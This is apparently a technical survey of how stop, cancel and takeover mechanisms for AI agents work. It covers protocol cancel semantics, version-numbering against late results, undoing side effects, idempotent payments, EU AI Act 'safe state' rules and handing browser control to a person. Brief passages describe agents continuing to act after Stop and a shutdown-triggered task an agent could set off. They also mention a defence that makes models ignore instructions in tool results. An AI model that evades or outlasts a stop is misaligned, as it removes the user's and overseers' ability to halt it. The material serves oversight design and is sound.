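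Products vary in how much they report about the result of a cancel request. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, a command for cancelling A2A tasks, prints the task's resulting state, which is unchanged if the task had already finished. Edison Scientific's *cancel_task()* returns "true" only if the task was in progress and is now cancelled, which is a firmer guarantee than either protocol provides. A "false" doesn't distinguish a task that succeeded from one that failed.

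Anduril, a defence company, has a task interface that allows agents to reject cancel requests. These agents can be physical equipment with an unreliable connection, so stopping may not always be possible or wise. If the system hasn't yet sent a task to an agent, *Cancel task*, a feature still in beta, cancels it at once and records the reason. Otherwise, it forwards the request and the agent determines whether cancellation is possible. The agent must then either set the task to a terminal status or, if it can't stop, attach an error marked "rejected" with a message explaining why.

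The message gives the person something to act on, which an MCP server can omit. But a program can easily misread the first reply, because the documentation labels the normal response "Task cancellation was successful". If the task is already with an agent, the system has only passed the request along, and the agent may still refuse. Anyone who connects A2A to Anduril's interface could also misread "rejected", which means in A2A that the agent won't do the task and in Anduril's interface that it won't cancel the task.

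### Pressing Stop at one, three and five seconds

Whether a cancellation can work depends mostly on when it arrives. In this example, which uses invented but plausible times, the traveller approves the payment of 280 euros at 0 seconds. The harness spends two seconds checking that the fare hasn't changed, then sends the payment request at 2.0 seconds. The request reaches the airline at 2.3. At 4.0 the airline commits, which means it charges the card and issues the ticket in one step that it can't abandon halfway. The confirmation reaches the harness at 4.3.

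| Stop pressed at | Where the payment is | What the screen should show at once | What it should show in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Still in the harness | "Cancelled. No payment was sent." | The same |
| 3.0 s | In flight | "Cancelling. The payment request has already gone to the airline. Checking whether it went through." | "Cancelled. The airline did not charge you." Or: "Too late to cancel. You have a ticket for 280 euros." |
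| 5.0 s | Committed and confirmed | "Already booked before you pressed Stop. You have a ticket for 280 euros." | The same |

At 1.0 seconds the harness still holds the request, so it deletes the request and moves the task straight to "cancelled" without needing confirmation from any other computer.

If the traveller presses cancel at 3.0 seconds, the request reaches the airline at 3.3, 0.7 seconds before the charge. She pays nothing if the airline's software checks for cancellations just before it commits; otherwise she gets a ticket. Had she pressed at 3.8, the request would have arrived at 4.1, too late to stop the charge whether or not the software checked. The harness can't distinguish these cases when she presses the button, because from 2.0 to 4.3 seconds it has sent a payment and received no reply, even though the ticket already exists for the last 0.3 seconds.

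The harness records this interval as "cancellation requested", and the screen needs a separate label for it too. If the screen showed "Cancelled" at 3.0 seconds, the traveller might reasonably book a different flight at once and end up with two tickets. MCP's rules include a milder version of this advice, that an application should show that someone has requested cancellation.

At 5.0 seconds the task has already completed and can't be cancelled. If the airline's booking runs as an MCP task, its server may still acknowledge the cancel request with the same empty reply it would have sent at 3.0 seconds, so the screen shouldn't base its message on that reply. Returning the ticket would be a new action under the airline's refund rules.

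If the connection drops at 3.5 seconds and the airline's site stays unreachable, the harness can't fill in the last column of the table. It should keep the task in "cancellation requested" and show a message such as "The airline hasn't confirmed whether it charged you. Check your bookings before you try again." A rule like a2akit's, which marks a task "canceled" after a minute without a response, is reasonable for a report that nobody wants any more. For a payment, it could tell the user that the purchase was canceled when the airline had already charged them.

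If the agent books through the airline's ordinary website, the same three cases arise, but the agent has less help in handling them. Clicking "Pay" doesn't give it a task ID or a way to request cancellation. Closing the page stops the browser from waiting for a response, but the airline's server may well finish the charge. The harness then has to look for evidence of whether the booking went through, such as a confirmation email or an entry in the airline's list of bookings.

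### The case for cooperative rules, and its limits

People reasonably expect a Stop button to stop things. The person pressing it usually can't see which layer the work has reached, and may be watching damage happen. To them, a protocol that lets a server acknowledge the request and carry on looks like a promise the server is free to break.

A protocol cannot force another company's computer to stop. A stricter rule would mostly change what servers report. MCP's 2025 design, for example, required them to report "cancelled" whether or not the work had ended. The receiver of a cancel request is also the only party that can know whether stopping is safe. If an airline obeyed a request after charging the card but before issuing the ticket, the traveller would have paid without getting a seat.

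Those arguments justify letting a server finish, but not without reporting that it will, and MCP's rules on this are weaker than they need to be. Anduril's agents have to give a reason when they can't stop, and a program that supports cancellation under the Agent Client Protocol has to answer the request it cancelled. Both rules can be followed even when the work can't be stopped. MCP could likewise require a server to report that it won't stop a task, or that the task has passed the point where it can be stopped, and the harness could show this to the person straight away. This would mean some extra work for servers whose front end doesn't know what its workers are doing, the difficulty that led MCP's designers to the empty acknowledgement.

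The harness can do much of what the user expects without help from any server. Once she presses Stop, it can refuse every new tool call, including calls the model has already written but the harness hasn't yet run. A late reply from the airline may still update the record, but it must not set the agent working again, so the harness has to keep track of numbered versions of the work. If the agent keeps clicking for another minute while the screen shows "Cancelling", the Stop button has failed, even if every server followed its protocol.

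That leaves the actions already in flight, and a harness can limit their number. It can send payments and other consequential requests one at a time, so that at most one is on the network when the user presses Stop. It can also hold each one briefly before sending it, as some email programs do to let people undo a message. The press at 1.0 seconds succeeded only because the harness happened to spend two seconds checking the fare. A deliberate five-second pause would slow every booking slightly, but it would guarantee the traveller five seconds in which Stop works.

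## How is cancelled work kept from taking effect later?

After a Stop or a correction, the harness can refuse every new tool call, but results from older calls keep arriving. Suppose the traveller's agent is searching Friday flights when she types "make it Saturday instead". The harness starts a second search, which returns Saturday fares in two seconds, but the Friday search went to a slower server and returns in five. If the harness uses whichever result arrives last, the agent fills in the form with a Friday flight, even though the correction reached it in time.

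A plain Stop has the same problem. A harness normally calls the model with each tool result it receives, so a late result can restart an agent the traveller believes she has stopped.

### What can still arrive

Text that the model has already written may be waiting in a buffer between the server and the screen. Programs that control Claude Code through Anthropic's Python kit can stop it with interrupt(), but Anthropic warns that this leaves the interrupted task's messages in the buffer. The program has to read and discard those messages before it reads the response to a new question. A program that skips this step and reads only one response gets the old task's messages, so the traveller might ask about Saturday and see the end of the answer about Friday.

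Computation is harder to cancel. Once a server has sent a long stretch of work to its graphics processors, it can't withdraw that work, which continues until the server next checks for changes. The new request may have to wait.

Tool results can come from commands that went into the background long ago. In Claude Code, a background task that ends can start a new turn without any message from the user. The Python kit labels the result of such a turn with its origin, but Anthropic advises against discarding results based on that label alone, because the same turn may also answer something the user typed while it was running. A harness also needs to check whether the work still belongs to the current plan, which the label doesn't show.

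Even messages the user has queued can still run after a Stop. According to HexDocs' *ClaudeAgentSDK.InterruptReceipt*, the documentation of a port of this kit to another programming language, recent versions of Claude Code respond to an interrupt with a list of the queued messages that will still run unless the program cancels them first. If the traveller had queued "then book a hotel near the airport", her Stop could end the flight search and start the hotel booking.

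### Numbering the runs

The general remedy is to give each run an execution version, a number that the harness increases whenever the plan changes.

1. The harness stores the current number with the task.
2. It labels every model request, tool call and sub-agent with the number that was current when the work started.
3. When the person stops the task or changes the plan, the harness raises the number before it does anything else.
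4. Wherever a piece of work is about to take effect, the harness compares its label with the current number and rejects an old one.

In pseudocode:

```
on a stop or a change of plan:
    version = version + 1
    ask all work with an older label to stop

when starting any work:
    label it with version

when a result labelled v arrives:
    write it to the log
    if v == version:
        give it to the model and continue

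when an action labelled v is about to take effect:
    if v == version: carry it out
    otherwise: refuse it
```

The Friday search is numbered 7. The correction raises the number to 8, which the Saturday search uses. When the Friday fares arrive, the harness logs them but does nothing else with them. The outcome is the same whichever search finishes first, so there is no race condition. A plain Stop also raises the number, but nothing starts under the new one until the traveller asks for something else. A pause doesn't change the number, because the same run will resume.

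In the first block, the harness raises the number without first waiting for confirmation that the old work has stopped. If it waited, everything that arrived in the meantime would still count as current.

The comparison and the action also have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise the number can rise after the comparison succeeds but before the payment request leaves. On one computer, a lock prevents this by making the correction wait until the request has been sent, or the request wait until the correction has been recorded. Once the request is on the network, raising the number in the harness can't stop it.

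The log records late replies, although MCP advises ignoring them, because a late reply to a payment may be the only evidence that the traveller owns a ticket. The harness should use that reply to correct the task's record.

The numbers must never repeat. In OpenAI's Codex, a voice conversation could disconnect and resume through several sessions, and the counter that numbered its turns restarted at zero in each one. A new response could then attach to an older turn with the same number and appear higher up in the history, which also put actions tied to a turn at risk (guinness-oai, 2026, *Use unique IDs for realtime-routed turns*). A fix in June 2026 gave every turn a unique identifier. For a booking that may outlive a crash or restart, the harness should save the number with the task instead of keeping it in a running program's memory.

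A version check can also protect the person's messages. In Codex, a turn is one user request and the work that follows it. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes a command for adding a message to a turn in progress. The sender must include the identifier of the intended turn, and the command fails if that turn is not active. This prevents a correction meant for a flight booking from being added to a hotel booking that has just started. Codex also has a command that ends a turn as "interrupted", and a separate, experimental one that stops commands still running in the background.

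### Where the check has to sit

A harness that checks the version only when work starts will miss changes made while the work is running. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) demonstrates a similar mistake. Its agents planned from a requirement that the owner revised once before they acted. One comparison system fetched the owner's latest data only after the model had generated its action from the old data. It sent the outdated action and failed all 30 tasks.

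The researchers then gave the revised requirement to the agent that carried out the plan before it generated anything. It chose the right action in 28 of the 30 tasks but again completed none, because a second agent, which audited the first, was still reading the old requirement and followed the correct action with a mistaken repair. So the label has to reach every agent whose output can change something, including those that only check other agents' work. The experiment included only one revision, at a convenient moment, and didn't test changes that arrive while a model is writing.

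The check also has to be close to the side effect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks (libraries for building harnesses), including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In one test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was busy on a separate thread, which runs alongside the main program. On all five Python frameworks, the program that requested the cancellation was told that the run was cancelled, but the tool's effect happened afterwards. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped cleanly on the three frameworks where Khan tried them. Similar code on the JavaScript version of LangGraph did not, because JavaScript cannot interrupt that kind of work from outside.

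These tests used tiny programs and no AI model, so they show that a late effect can happen but not how often. Khan ranks the fault below others in the study because it usually involves only the one action in progress.

Khan's repair is a separate program, SoundGate, that must admit each tool's action just before it takes effect. After a cancellation, SoundGate rejects whatever the old run submits, so the tool's thread keeps running but can no longer change anything. In Khan's tests, this blocked every violation on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. A tool could still bypass SoundGate by opening its own connection to the airline, so Khan also describes ways to have the operating system block network traffic that doesn't go through the gate.

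### RETIRE, a version check inside the model server

The server that runs the model also produces late results. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, a system built at NVIDIA to handle them. It extends vLLM, widely used open-source software that runs language models for many users at once.

One example is a coding agent whose user interrupts to ask that it keep an existing interface and change only the code behind it. By then, the server has read the whole repository for the old plan. It needs to stop the old plan's output and should stop using processor time on it. But the new plan begins with the same repository, and reading it again would waste several seconds. The server can avoid this by reusing the KV cache, which stores its intermediate results for text it has already read.

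An ordinary server tracks requests and aborts one by taking it off the schedule. RETIRE separates resources from authority, which an ordinary abort handles together. A request owns resources such as memory, while an execution version owns the authority to publish output or change stored state. The old plan can therefore lose its authority at once and release its memory later. Zhang and colleagues summarise the rule as "revoke first, preserve second", and RETIRE applies it in five stages.

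1. **Advance.** The server makes the new version current. From then on it rejects queued output and new writes that carry the old number.
2. **Fence.** It starts no more work for the old version, and brings the work already running to a halt at the next safe point. It also collects confirmation that the old version has finished writing to memory.
3. **Align.** It finds the longest opening stretch of text that the old and new plans share, and checks that the stored results for it are complete and match the model's settings.
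4. **Resume.** The new version starts from those stored results and processes only the text that differs.
5. **Reclaim.** The server frees the old version's remaining memory in the background, while the new version is already running.

In 18 trials where the researchers aborted a request, the unmodified server still delivered 170 tokens (pieces of words) from the abandoned runs to the receiving programs, or about nine per trial. Those tokens had already left the scheduler and were waiting in internal queues. RETIRE checks the version again at delivery, and no old tokens got through. Nine tokens might be only a few stray words on a screen, but they could also complete a tool call, which a harness without its own check might then run.

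The delay came from work that the server couldn't interrupt. When the old plan was in the middle of reading a long text, the new plan waited 3.21 seconds for the unmodified server to reach a point where it could switch. Adding stopping points inside the computation cut this wait to 0.129 seconds. The whole changeover, including the new plan's own reading, fell by a smaller proportion, from 14.6 to 9.86 seconds.

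With RETIRE, the new plan's first token arrived a median 17.1% sooner, after 951 milliseconds instead of 1,127. Stopping the old work quickly saved 5.6% by itself, and reusing the shared text saved 10.3%. The comparison was with a server that aborts and then reads everything again from the start, which is a weak baseline because many servers already reuse stored text when they still have it. RETIRE was 1 to 2% slower than the unmodified server when the ordinary cache had kept all the shared text, but recovery was up to 6.87 times as fast when other requests had filled the memory and pushed that text out.

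RETIRE made the largest difference when users corrected an agent repeatedly. The researchers tested it on the two busiest minutes from a month of recorded coding-agent sessions, when users interrupted and restarted three conversations a total of 24 times. The unmodified server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output before the test's cut-off. With RETIRE, the server delivered no obsolete tokens and all nine made progress. The timings were real, but the researchers replaced the conversations with fixed-length text and chose the month's worst window, so most users would never see a gap this large. RETIRE slowed text generation by about 1% on uninterrupted work.

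RETIRE controls what leaves the model server. Zhang and colleagues leave external actions to the agent's own software, so RETIRE can't recall an email that the harness has already sent because of a tool call from the old plan. A harness that uses a model over the internet can't install RETIRE. It can get much of the same protection by labelling its requests and dropping any text that arrives from an old one, but the faster changeover is available only to whoever runs the server.

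### What the next turn has to include

A version check keeps the agent from acting on old results, but the abandoned plan is still in the conversation that the model reads. In *Codex "Stop" works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user describes pressing Esc, seeing the process stop and typing new constraints. Codex then went back to the old plan and repeated the same failing step. One report can't establish the cause, and the user suspected that the old run had never ended.

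An agent may also repeat cancelled work because its model has no record of the interruption. OpenAI's *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns* explains that Codex used to notify the program on the user's screen when a turn was interrupted, but recorded nothing that the model could see. On the next turn, the model might pick the work up again and repeat side effects, such as reopening a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into shared code).

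Codex now adds a hidden note to the conversation after an interruption. The note identifies the interrupted turn, gives the reason and instructs the model not to continue or repeat the work unless the user asks. It also warns that commands may have partly run and instructs the model to "verify current state before retrying". Codex saves the note before announcing the interruption because some programs reread the conversation as soon as they receive the announcement. Codex also keeps the note when it compacts a long conversation, a protection that Yue's rule seems to have lacked.

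The note is only text, however, and the developers' test checks that it appears in the next request to a simulated server, not whether a model obeys it. In April, OpenAI (2026) changed the note for a mode in which several agents send each other messages, because in that mode it had looked as if the user, rather than the software, had written it.

Tool calls need more exact treatment. Anthropic's interface for Claude requires one result for every tool call, and rejects the next request if any is missing. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the results must come first in the next message, with any other text after them. If the traveller interrupts while two searches are running, the harness therefore has to write something in both places before it can pass on her new instruction. What it writes should depend on how far each call got:

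| What happened to the call | What the harness should write as its result |
|---|---|
| It never left the harness | "Not run. The user stopped the task first." |
| It was in flight | "Interrupted after sending. The outcome is unknown; check before trying again." |
| It finished | The real result, with a note that the user has since changed the plan |

The interface would accept an empty result, or a plain "cancelled" in every case, but either might lead the model to pay a second time. If the real result of an in-flight call arrives later, the harness can pass it on as a separate message. Claude Code does something similar when it moves a slow call to the background. It puts a placeholder in the call's result and sends the real result later in a notification.

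The placeholder result should give only the status, and an instruction such as "make it Saturday instead" should follow as the user's own message. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, Claude may refuse to act on instructions it finds in a tool result, or ask the user to confirm them. The same defence may have made models ignore Munirathinam's halt notices.

Claude Code's Python kit reports why a turn ended, which can help the harness choose what to write. Two of the possible reasons are "aborted_streaming" and "aborted_tools". Judging by the names, the first covers an interruption while the model was writing, and the second covers one while tools were running, when an action may have taken effect. Either can also follow a refused permission, so neither proves that the person pressed Stop.

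In Google's Gemini Live API, a service for spoken and video conversations, the server responds to a user's interruption by sending the harness the identifiers of tool calls to cancel. According to pub.dev's *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*, the harness may attempt to undo any side effects of those calls. The message doesn't show which of the calls have already run, so the harness has to find that out.

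### Cutting a voice agent's record to what the listener heard

Voice agents have a further problem, because the server generates speech faster than the user hears it. Suppose the agent says, "There's a flight at 10:40 for 280 euros, but that fare doesn't include a suitcase," and the traveller interrupts after "280 euros" with "Great, book it." The server had already generated the whole sentence, so its record includes the part she didn't hear, and the model would reasonably conclude that she had accepted the fare without a suitcase.

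OpenAI's interface for voice agents has a command to correct this. The program on the traveller's phone sends the server the point where playback stopped. The server cuts the audio there and deletes its transcript of that message, so that the model's input contains no text she hasn't heard.

Deepgram, a speech software company, returns the words themselves. In its *Interruption handling*, the program stops playback and reports how far it got, and the server replies with the text spoken and the text remaining. The program then adds only the spoken text to the model's record. This keeps "280 euros" in the conversation but leaves out the suitcase, so the agent has a reason to mention the suitcase before it books.

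## What becomes of the steps already taken when an agent is stopped?

An execution version stops an abandoned plan from doing anything more, but it can't undo what the plan has already done. Suppose the traveller has expanded her request to include a flight, a hotel and a message to the friend she is visiting. By the time she presses Stop, her agent may have paid for the flight, filled in half of the hotel's form and told the friend when to expect her.

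In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) compares halting an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators follow a set order because an abrupt halt can cause an accident. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each one.

### Four kinds of side effect

How much a harness can clean up depends on the kind of side effect each step had.

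| Kind | Example | What the harness can do after a stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discardable | A draft email, a file in a sandbox | Delete it | Nothing |
| Reversible | A moved file, a changed calendar entry | Restore the earlier state | Nothing, unless someone has already seen or used the changed version |
| Compensable | A card charge, a booking | Take a compensating action, such as requesting a refund | Two entries on the card statement, and perhaps a fee |
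| Irrevocable | A sent email | At most, send a correction | The original message |

Reversing a step requires a record of the earlier state. The harness can move a file back only if it recorded the old location, and it shouldn't overwrite changes a person has made since. Compensation is a new action that offsets the old one, so it can itself fail or cost money.

An action can change from one kind to another as time passes. If an email program holds messages for ten seconds before sending them, an email is discardable for those ten seconds and irrevocable afterwards. A ticket may be refundable only until midnight. The harness therefore needs to store the deadline along with the kind.

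*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, points out that effects on outside services often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own those services. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back. That is a small number, even though many of the others probably didn't need one because the survey also covers research on memory.

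### When no reply comes back

The hardest step to clean up is one whose outcome the harness has no record of, such as the payment sent just before the traveller pressed Stop. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, specifies a way to make such a request safe to send again.

Repeating a request is harmless if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Choosing seat 14C is idempotent, but buying a ticket isn't. An idempotency key lets a server treat repeated purchase requests as one purchase:

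1. Before sending the payment, the harness generates a long random label and saves it with the task.
2. It sends the label with the request, and the airline stores the label with the result.
3. If no reply comes, the harness sends the identical request again with the same label.
4. The airline recognises the label. If the payment has gone through, it replies accordingly and doesn't charge again. If it is still processing the first request, it returns a "conflict" error and the harness waits.

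If a second request arrives with the same label but different contents, such as a price of 340 euros instead of 280, the server should reject it. The server can detect the change by comparing checksums of the two requests.

A server may delete old keys, so a retry after that could buy a second ticket. Jena and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar server may ignore the key. Payment companies such as Stripe, Adyen and PayPal support keys, but not all in the same format, so the harness has to follow each service's rules.

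If a model receives no result for a payment, it may request the payment again in a new tool call. If the harness generates a new idempotency key for every call, the airline will treat the two requests as unrelated purchases. The key should belong to the step in the plan ("pay for the flight"), so that any repeat of that step uses the same key.

Once the traveller has cancelled, the harness should make a status query, a request that changes nothing, such as looking up her bookings. Even a safe retry would make the purchase she just cancelled if the first request never reached the airline.

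If the query finds a ticket, the purchase went through. If it finds none, the payment request may still be on its way, so the harness should query again after the longest time the airline could take to process it. A service could remove this uncertainty by letting the harness void a key, so that a late request carrying it would fail, but the draft standard has no such operation. If a service offers neither voiding nor a status query, the harness can only tell the traveller that the outcome is unknown.

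### Sagas and the person who pressed Stop

The idea of compensating actions comes from databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. To guarantee this, the database ties up resources until the transaction ends, so a transaction that runs for hours delays other users. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, that can interleave with other work. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the steps that did.

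For a trip with a flight, a hotel and a rental car, each booking would have a matching cancellation. If the car booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, in that order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Running the compensations automatically makes sense when a step fails, but less so when a person presses Stop, because she may want to keep some of what the agent has done. A traveller who stops her agent after it books a flight but before it books a hotel may be calling off the trip, or a friend may have offered her a place to stay. If the harness cancels the flight and she still plans to go, she loses her ticket and may have to pay more for a new one.

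When a user stops an agent, leaving finished steps in place is the better default, because she can usually still cancel a ticket, for example, a few minutes later. But refund deadlines pass, so the harness has to ask her promptly whether to undo those steps.

### A stop between the flight and the hotel

Suppose the airline will refund 220 of the 280 euros until midnight tomorrow. The traveller presses Stop while the agent is filling in the hotel's form.

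| Step | What the log shows | What the harness does at once |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Paid, with a booking reference | Keeps the ticket and looks up the refund terms |
| Calendar entry for the flight | Added | Leaves it until she decides about the flight |
| Online check-in on Thursday | Scheduled | Disables it and tells her |
| Hotel | Form half complete, never submitted | Closes the page and discards the details |
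| Email to her friend | Sent | Nothing yet, but offers to write a correction |

The screen could then read: "Stopped. No hotel booked. You have a ticket for 280 euros. If you cancel it before midnight tomorrow, the airline will refund 220 euros." Two buttons below the message let the user keep the flight or cancel it.

If the user cancels the flight, the refund should run as a new task, because a cancelled task can't do any more work. The refund needs its own idempotency key, since the connection can drop during a refund just as it can during a payment. If the airline refuses, the screen has to show that she still owns the ticket. The harness should remove the calendar entry and offer to email her friend only after the airline has accepted or refused the refund.

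If the harness had already sent the hotel request but received no reply, it would check with the hotel first, and she would then have the same choice about the room.

An agent can make a stop easier to handle by leaving the steps that are hard to undo until last. If it reserves a hotel with free cancellation before buying the flight, the user can stop it in between without losing money.

### What the harness has to write down

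*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design rules from someone who built a desktop harness, includes a rule that the harness should log a side effect before running it. If the harness logged a ticket payment afterwards, a crash between the payment and the log entry would leave no record of the purchase. If it writes the entry first, the worst case is a record of a payment that was never sent, which a status query can clear up.

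To stop the trip safely, the harness needs:

- the exact content of each action, the account it used and its execution version, all written before sending
- the idempotency key and the time of sending
- the outcome (never sent, no reply yet, succeeded or failed) and the outside service's reference number
- the way to undo the action, with its cost and deadline
- which steps depend on which others
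- everything that can still act, including background commands, sub-agents, scheduled jobs and access the agent has passed on
- what the person approved, and what she has since chosen to keep.

The list of things that can still act also determines the order of the shutdown. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a task that starts when an agent stops sending a regular signal. Stopping the agent would start that task, so the shutdown software has to disable the task first. The agent must not be able to edit the list. If the list is incomplete, the software can't identify all of the agent's work and may have to interrupt unrelated tasks too.

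Joshi then checked the harness against the catalogue. It passed the item on logging but failed the one called "a stop that is true everywhere". Of 30 items, it met 11, failed 14 and was not tested on 5. This is one harness, graded by its own builder, but the result suggests that keeping a good log is easier than stopping everything the log lists.

### Tools with an undo

Without such records, recovery depends on the model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes frameworks such as LangGraph in which the agent receives a prompt to recover, and the model infers how to undo a failed operation from the conversation and the tool descriptions. RAC instead finds a compensating operation for each tool.

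*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the 1987 saga to groups of agents by pairing every operation with a compensating one. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM creates the compensations when it builds the workflow and relies on the model's logic for them. STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken. *POLAR* objects that neither system lets anyone inspect how an action would be undone before it happens. For the traveller, this would mean learning the refund terms only after she had paid.

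Some newer systems delay outside effects. *Cordon* (2026) holds them until the whole task passes its checks, and once released, they no longer count as recoverable. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats each kind of effect differently. One of its examples is an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation.

Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately, because the agent can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. Once all the agent's calls have finished, the harness seals the transaction so that nothing more can be added. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive. If everything is in order, it commits by sending the email and accepting the reservations as final. If the flight fails, it cancels the reservations in reverse order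 and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent. They made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%, far more often than in normal use, and counted a run as successful only if it left no duplicates or leftovers. Atomix succeeded in 17 of the 30 tasks (57%), while six alternatives, including a saga, succeeded in between 0 and 7%. But a simpler method that restores a saved checkpoint and replays the work succeeded in 16, so this test doesn't show that Atomix recovers any better.

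A test with emails separated the two. In 500 trials, the workflow should have ended without sending its message.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with the email tool labelled wrongly | 300 |

The saga did badly because it acts only after the email has gone. Two other methods also sent nothing by mistake, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with Atomix's 17. All the methods delivered the 500 emails they should have sent. The last row shows how much the results depend on a developer labelling each tool correctly.

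The trials ended for reasons such as a failed tool, a timeout or outdated information, and none ended because a person pressed Stop. Atomix would presumably treat a stop like any other abort, so it would share the saga's problem of cancelling the flight without asking whether the traveller wanted to keep it. Holding an email until the end of the task also works only if the agent doesn't need a reply before then. An agent asking a hotel whether a room is free, for example, has to send the email during the task.

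### Where the outside service has no undo

Atomix can't guarantee an all-or-nothing result when a task has two irrevocable actions, because it has to release one before the other. If the second fails, the first has already happened, and Atomix stops and reports which actions went out and which failed. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no software on the agent's side can fix this. The outside services would have to let callers reserve an action first and then confirm or cancel it, and ordinary web services and mail servers don't.

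Atomix also controls only the calls that pass through its own adapters, small pieces of code that describe what each tool does. If the agent's general-purpose browser tool clicks "Pay" on a website, someone must already have coded the adapter to treat that click as a purchase.

Research on recovery has gaps. One benchmark's tasks only read data, so RAC's developers couldn't use it to study side effects. *Always-On Agents* found no work that measured how well an agent rolls back its actions after its permission to act lapses, which is roughly the traveller's situation once she presses Stop.

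### Article 14 and the "safe state"

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so a personal flight-booking agent is probably outside it. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered. Suppose a manager stops such an agent partway through 100 applications, after it has emailed 40 rejections. The manager can reverse the agent's decisions, which are its output, but can't recall the emails.

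*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 "(naively)" assumes that people can halt agents and reverse the agents' actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the article more practically, as requiring confirmation before high-impact steps and undo where technically feasible. It also recommends that software track which actions depend on each other, so that holding one for approval doesn't block unrelated ones.

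The meaning of "safe state" is still unsettled. Perez lists it among the questions the Act leaves open, and finds that none of 40 AI governance instruments from around the world fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, describes the requirement as a way to deactivate the system. It adds that a business continuity plan can restore the process the system supported, which helps the employer but doesn't settle what happens to the 40 applicants.

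One possible reading is that a safe state means undoing everything. That would be wrong for the traveller who wants to keep her flight, and impossible for the rejection emails. Another is that the system simply does nothing more, but that could leave someone with a charge and no ticket. Perez's chemical plant suggests a better reading, since a plant is safe when its contents can't do further harm while people decide what to do next. For a half-finished task, this would mean that:

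- nothing belonging to the task can still act
- the harness has finished or undone any step that is dangerous to leave halfway
- it has listed every remaining effect, including those with unknown outcomes
- a person has the list, with any deadlines, and the means to act on it.

In the recruitment case, the agent would send no more emails, and the manager would get the names of the 40 people and a way to reopen their applications.

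A technical standard may settle the meaning. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies that the German institute DIN published in August, has separate clauses called "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". This distinction fits the recruitment case, where the agent can reach a safe state without reversing anything. Public comments on the draft closed on 7 October.

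Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates don't depend on the standards being ready. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems that public authorities use. An employer could therefore start running a recruitment agent in 2026 and continue for years without the stop button that Article 14 requires.

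## How does a person take control from an agent mid-task, and how is control handed back?

A takeover, unlike a cancellation, leaves the task open. When a traveller takes the mouse to log in to an airline's site, the harness must stop the agent from clicking on the page while she works, then restart the agent on a page she has changed.

### Who may send input

A browser on a remote computer receives a person's clicks as messages. The tool agent-browser lets agents operate a browser, and its *Streaming* guide describes a click as two messages, a press and a release, each with a position on the page. The agent's clicks become the same kind of event, so the browser handles them the same way. Control of a browser or desktop is therefore permission to send it input. A takeover gives that permission to the person and should withdraw it from the agent. Products differ mainly in how strictly they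 block the agent's input.

Some tools leave the agent in control when a person steps in. agent-browser offers "pair browsing", in which the person's clicks and keystrokes go to the browser immediately while the agent works. This is convenient for closing a cookie banner that is blocking the agent. But the protocol has no message for claiming control, so the agent can still type into a field the person has just clicked.

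Other products pause the agent. Skyvern, a service that automates tasks on websites, has a Take Control button that pauses the agent and gives the person the mouse and keyboard. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that shows the agent's browser beside the chat and hands it over as soon as the user intervenes. In the simplest version of this design, the harness stops running the agent's loop but leaves the agent's connection to the browser open. Nothing then enforces the pause, so a sub-agent or script that doesn't check for it can still click.

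A firmer design switches off the agent's connection. AgentCore Browser, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs browsers for agents, gives each session two streams. AWS's *Resource and session management* describes an automation stream, which the agent uses to navigate, click and fill in forms, and a live-view stream, which a person uses to watch and interact. The command documented in AWS's *update-browser-stream* sets the automation stream to ENABLED or DISABLED. The live view has no such setting, so the person can always reach the page. AWS's *Managing Browser Sessions* suggests disabling automation while someone enters login details that the agent shouldn't see. LlamaIndex, a library for building agents, provides one command to pause AgentCore automation and another to resume it.

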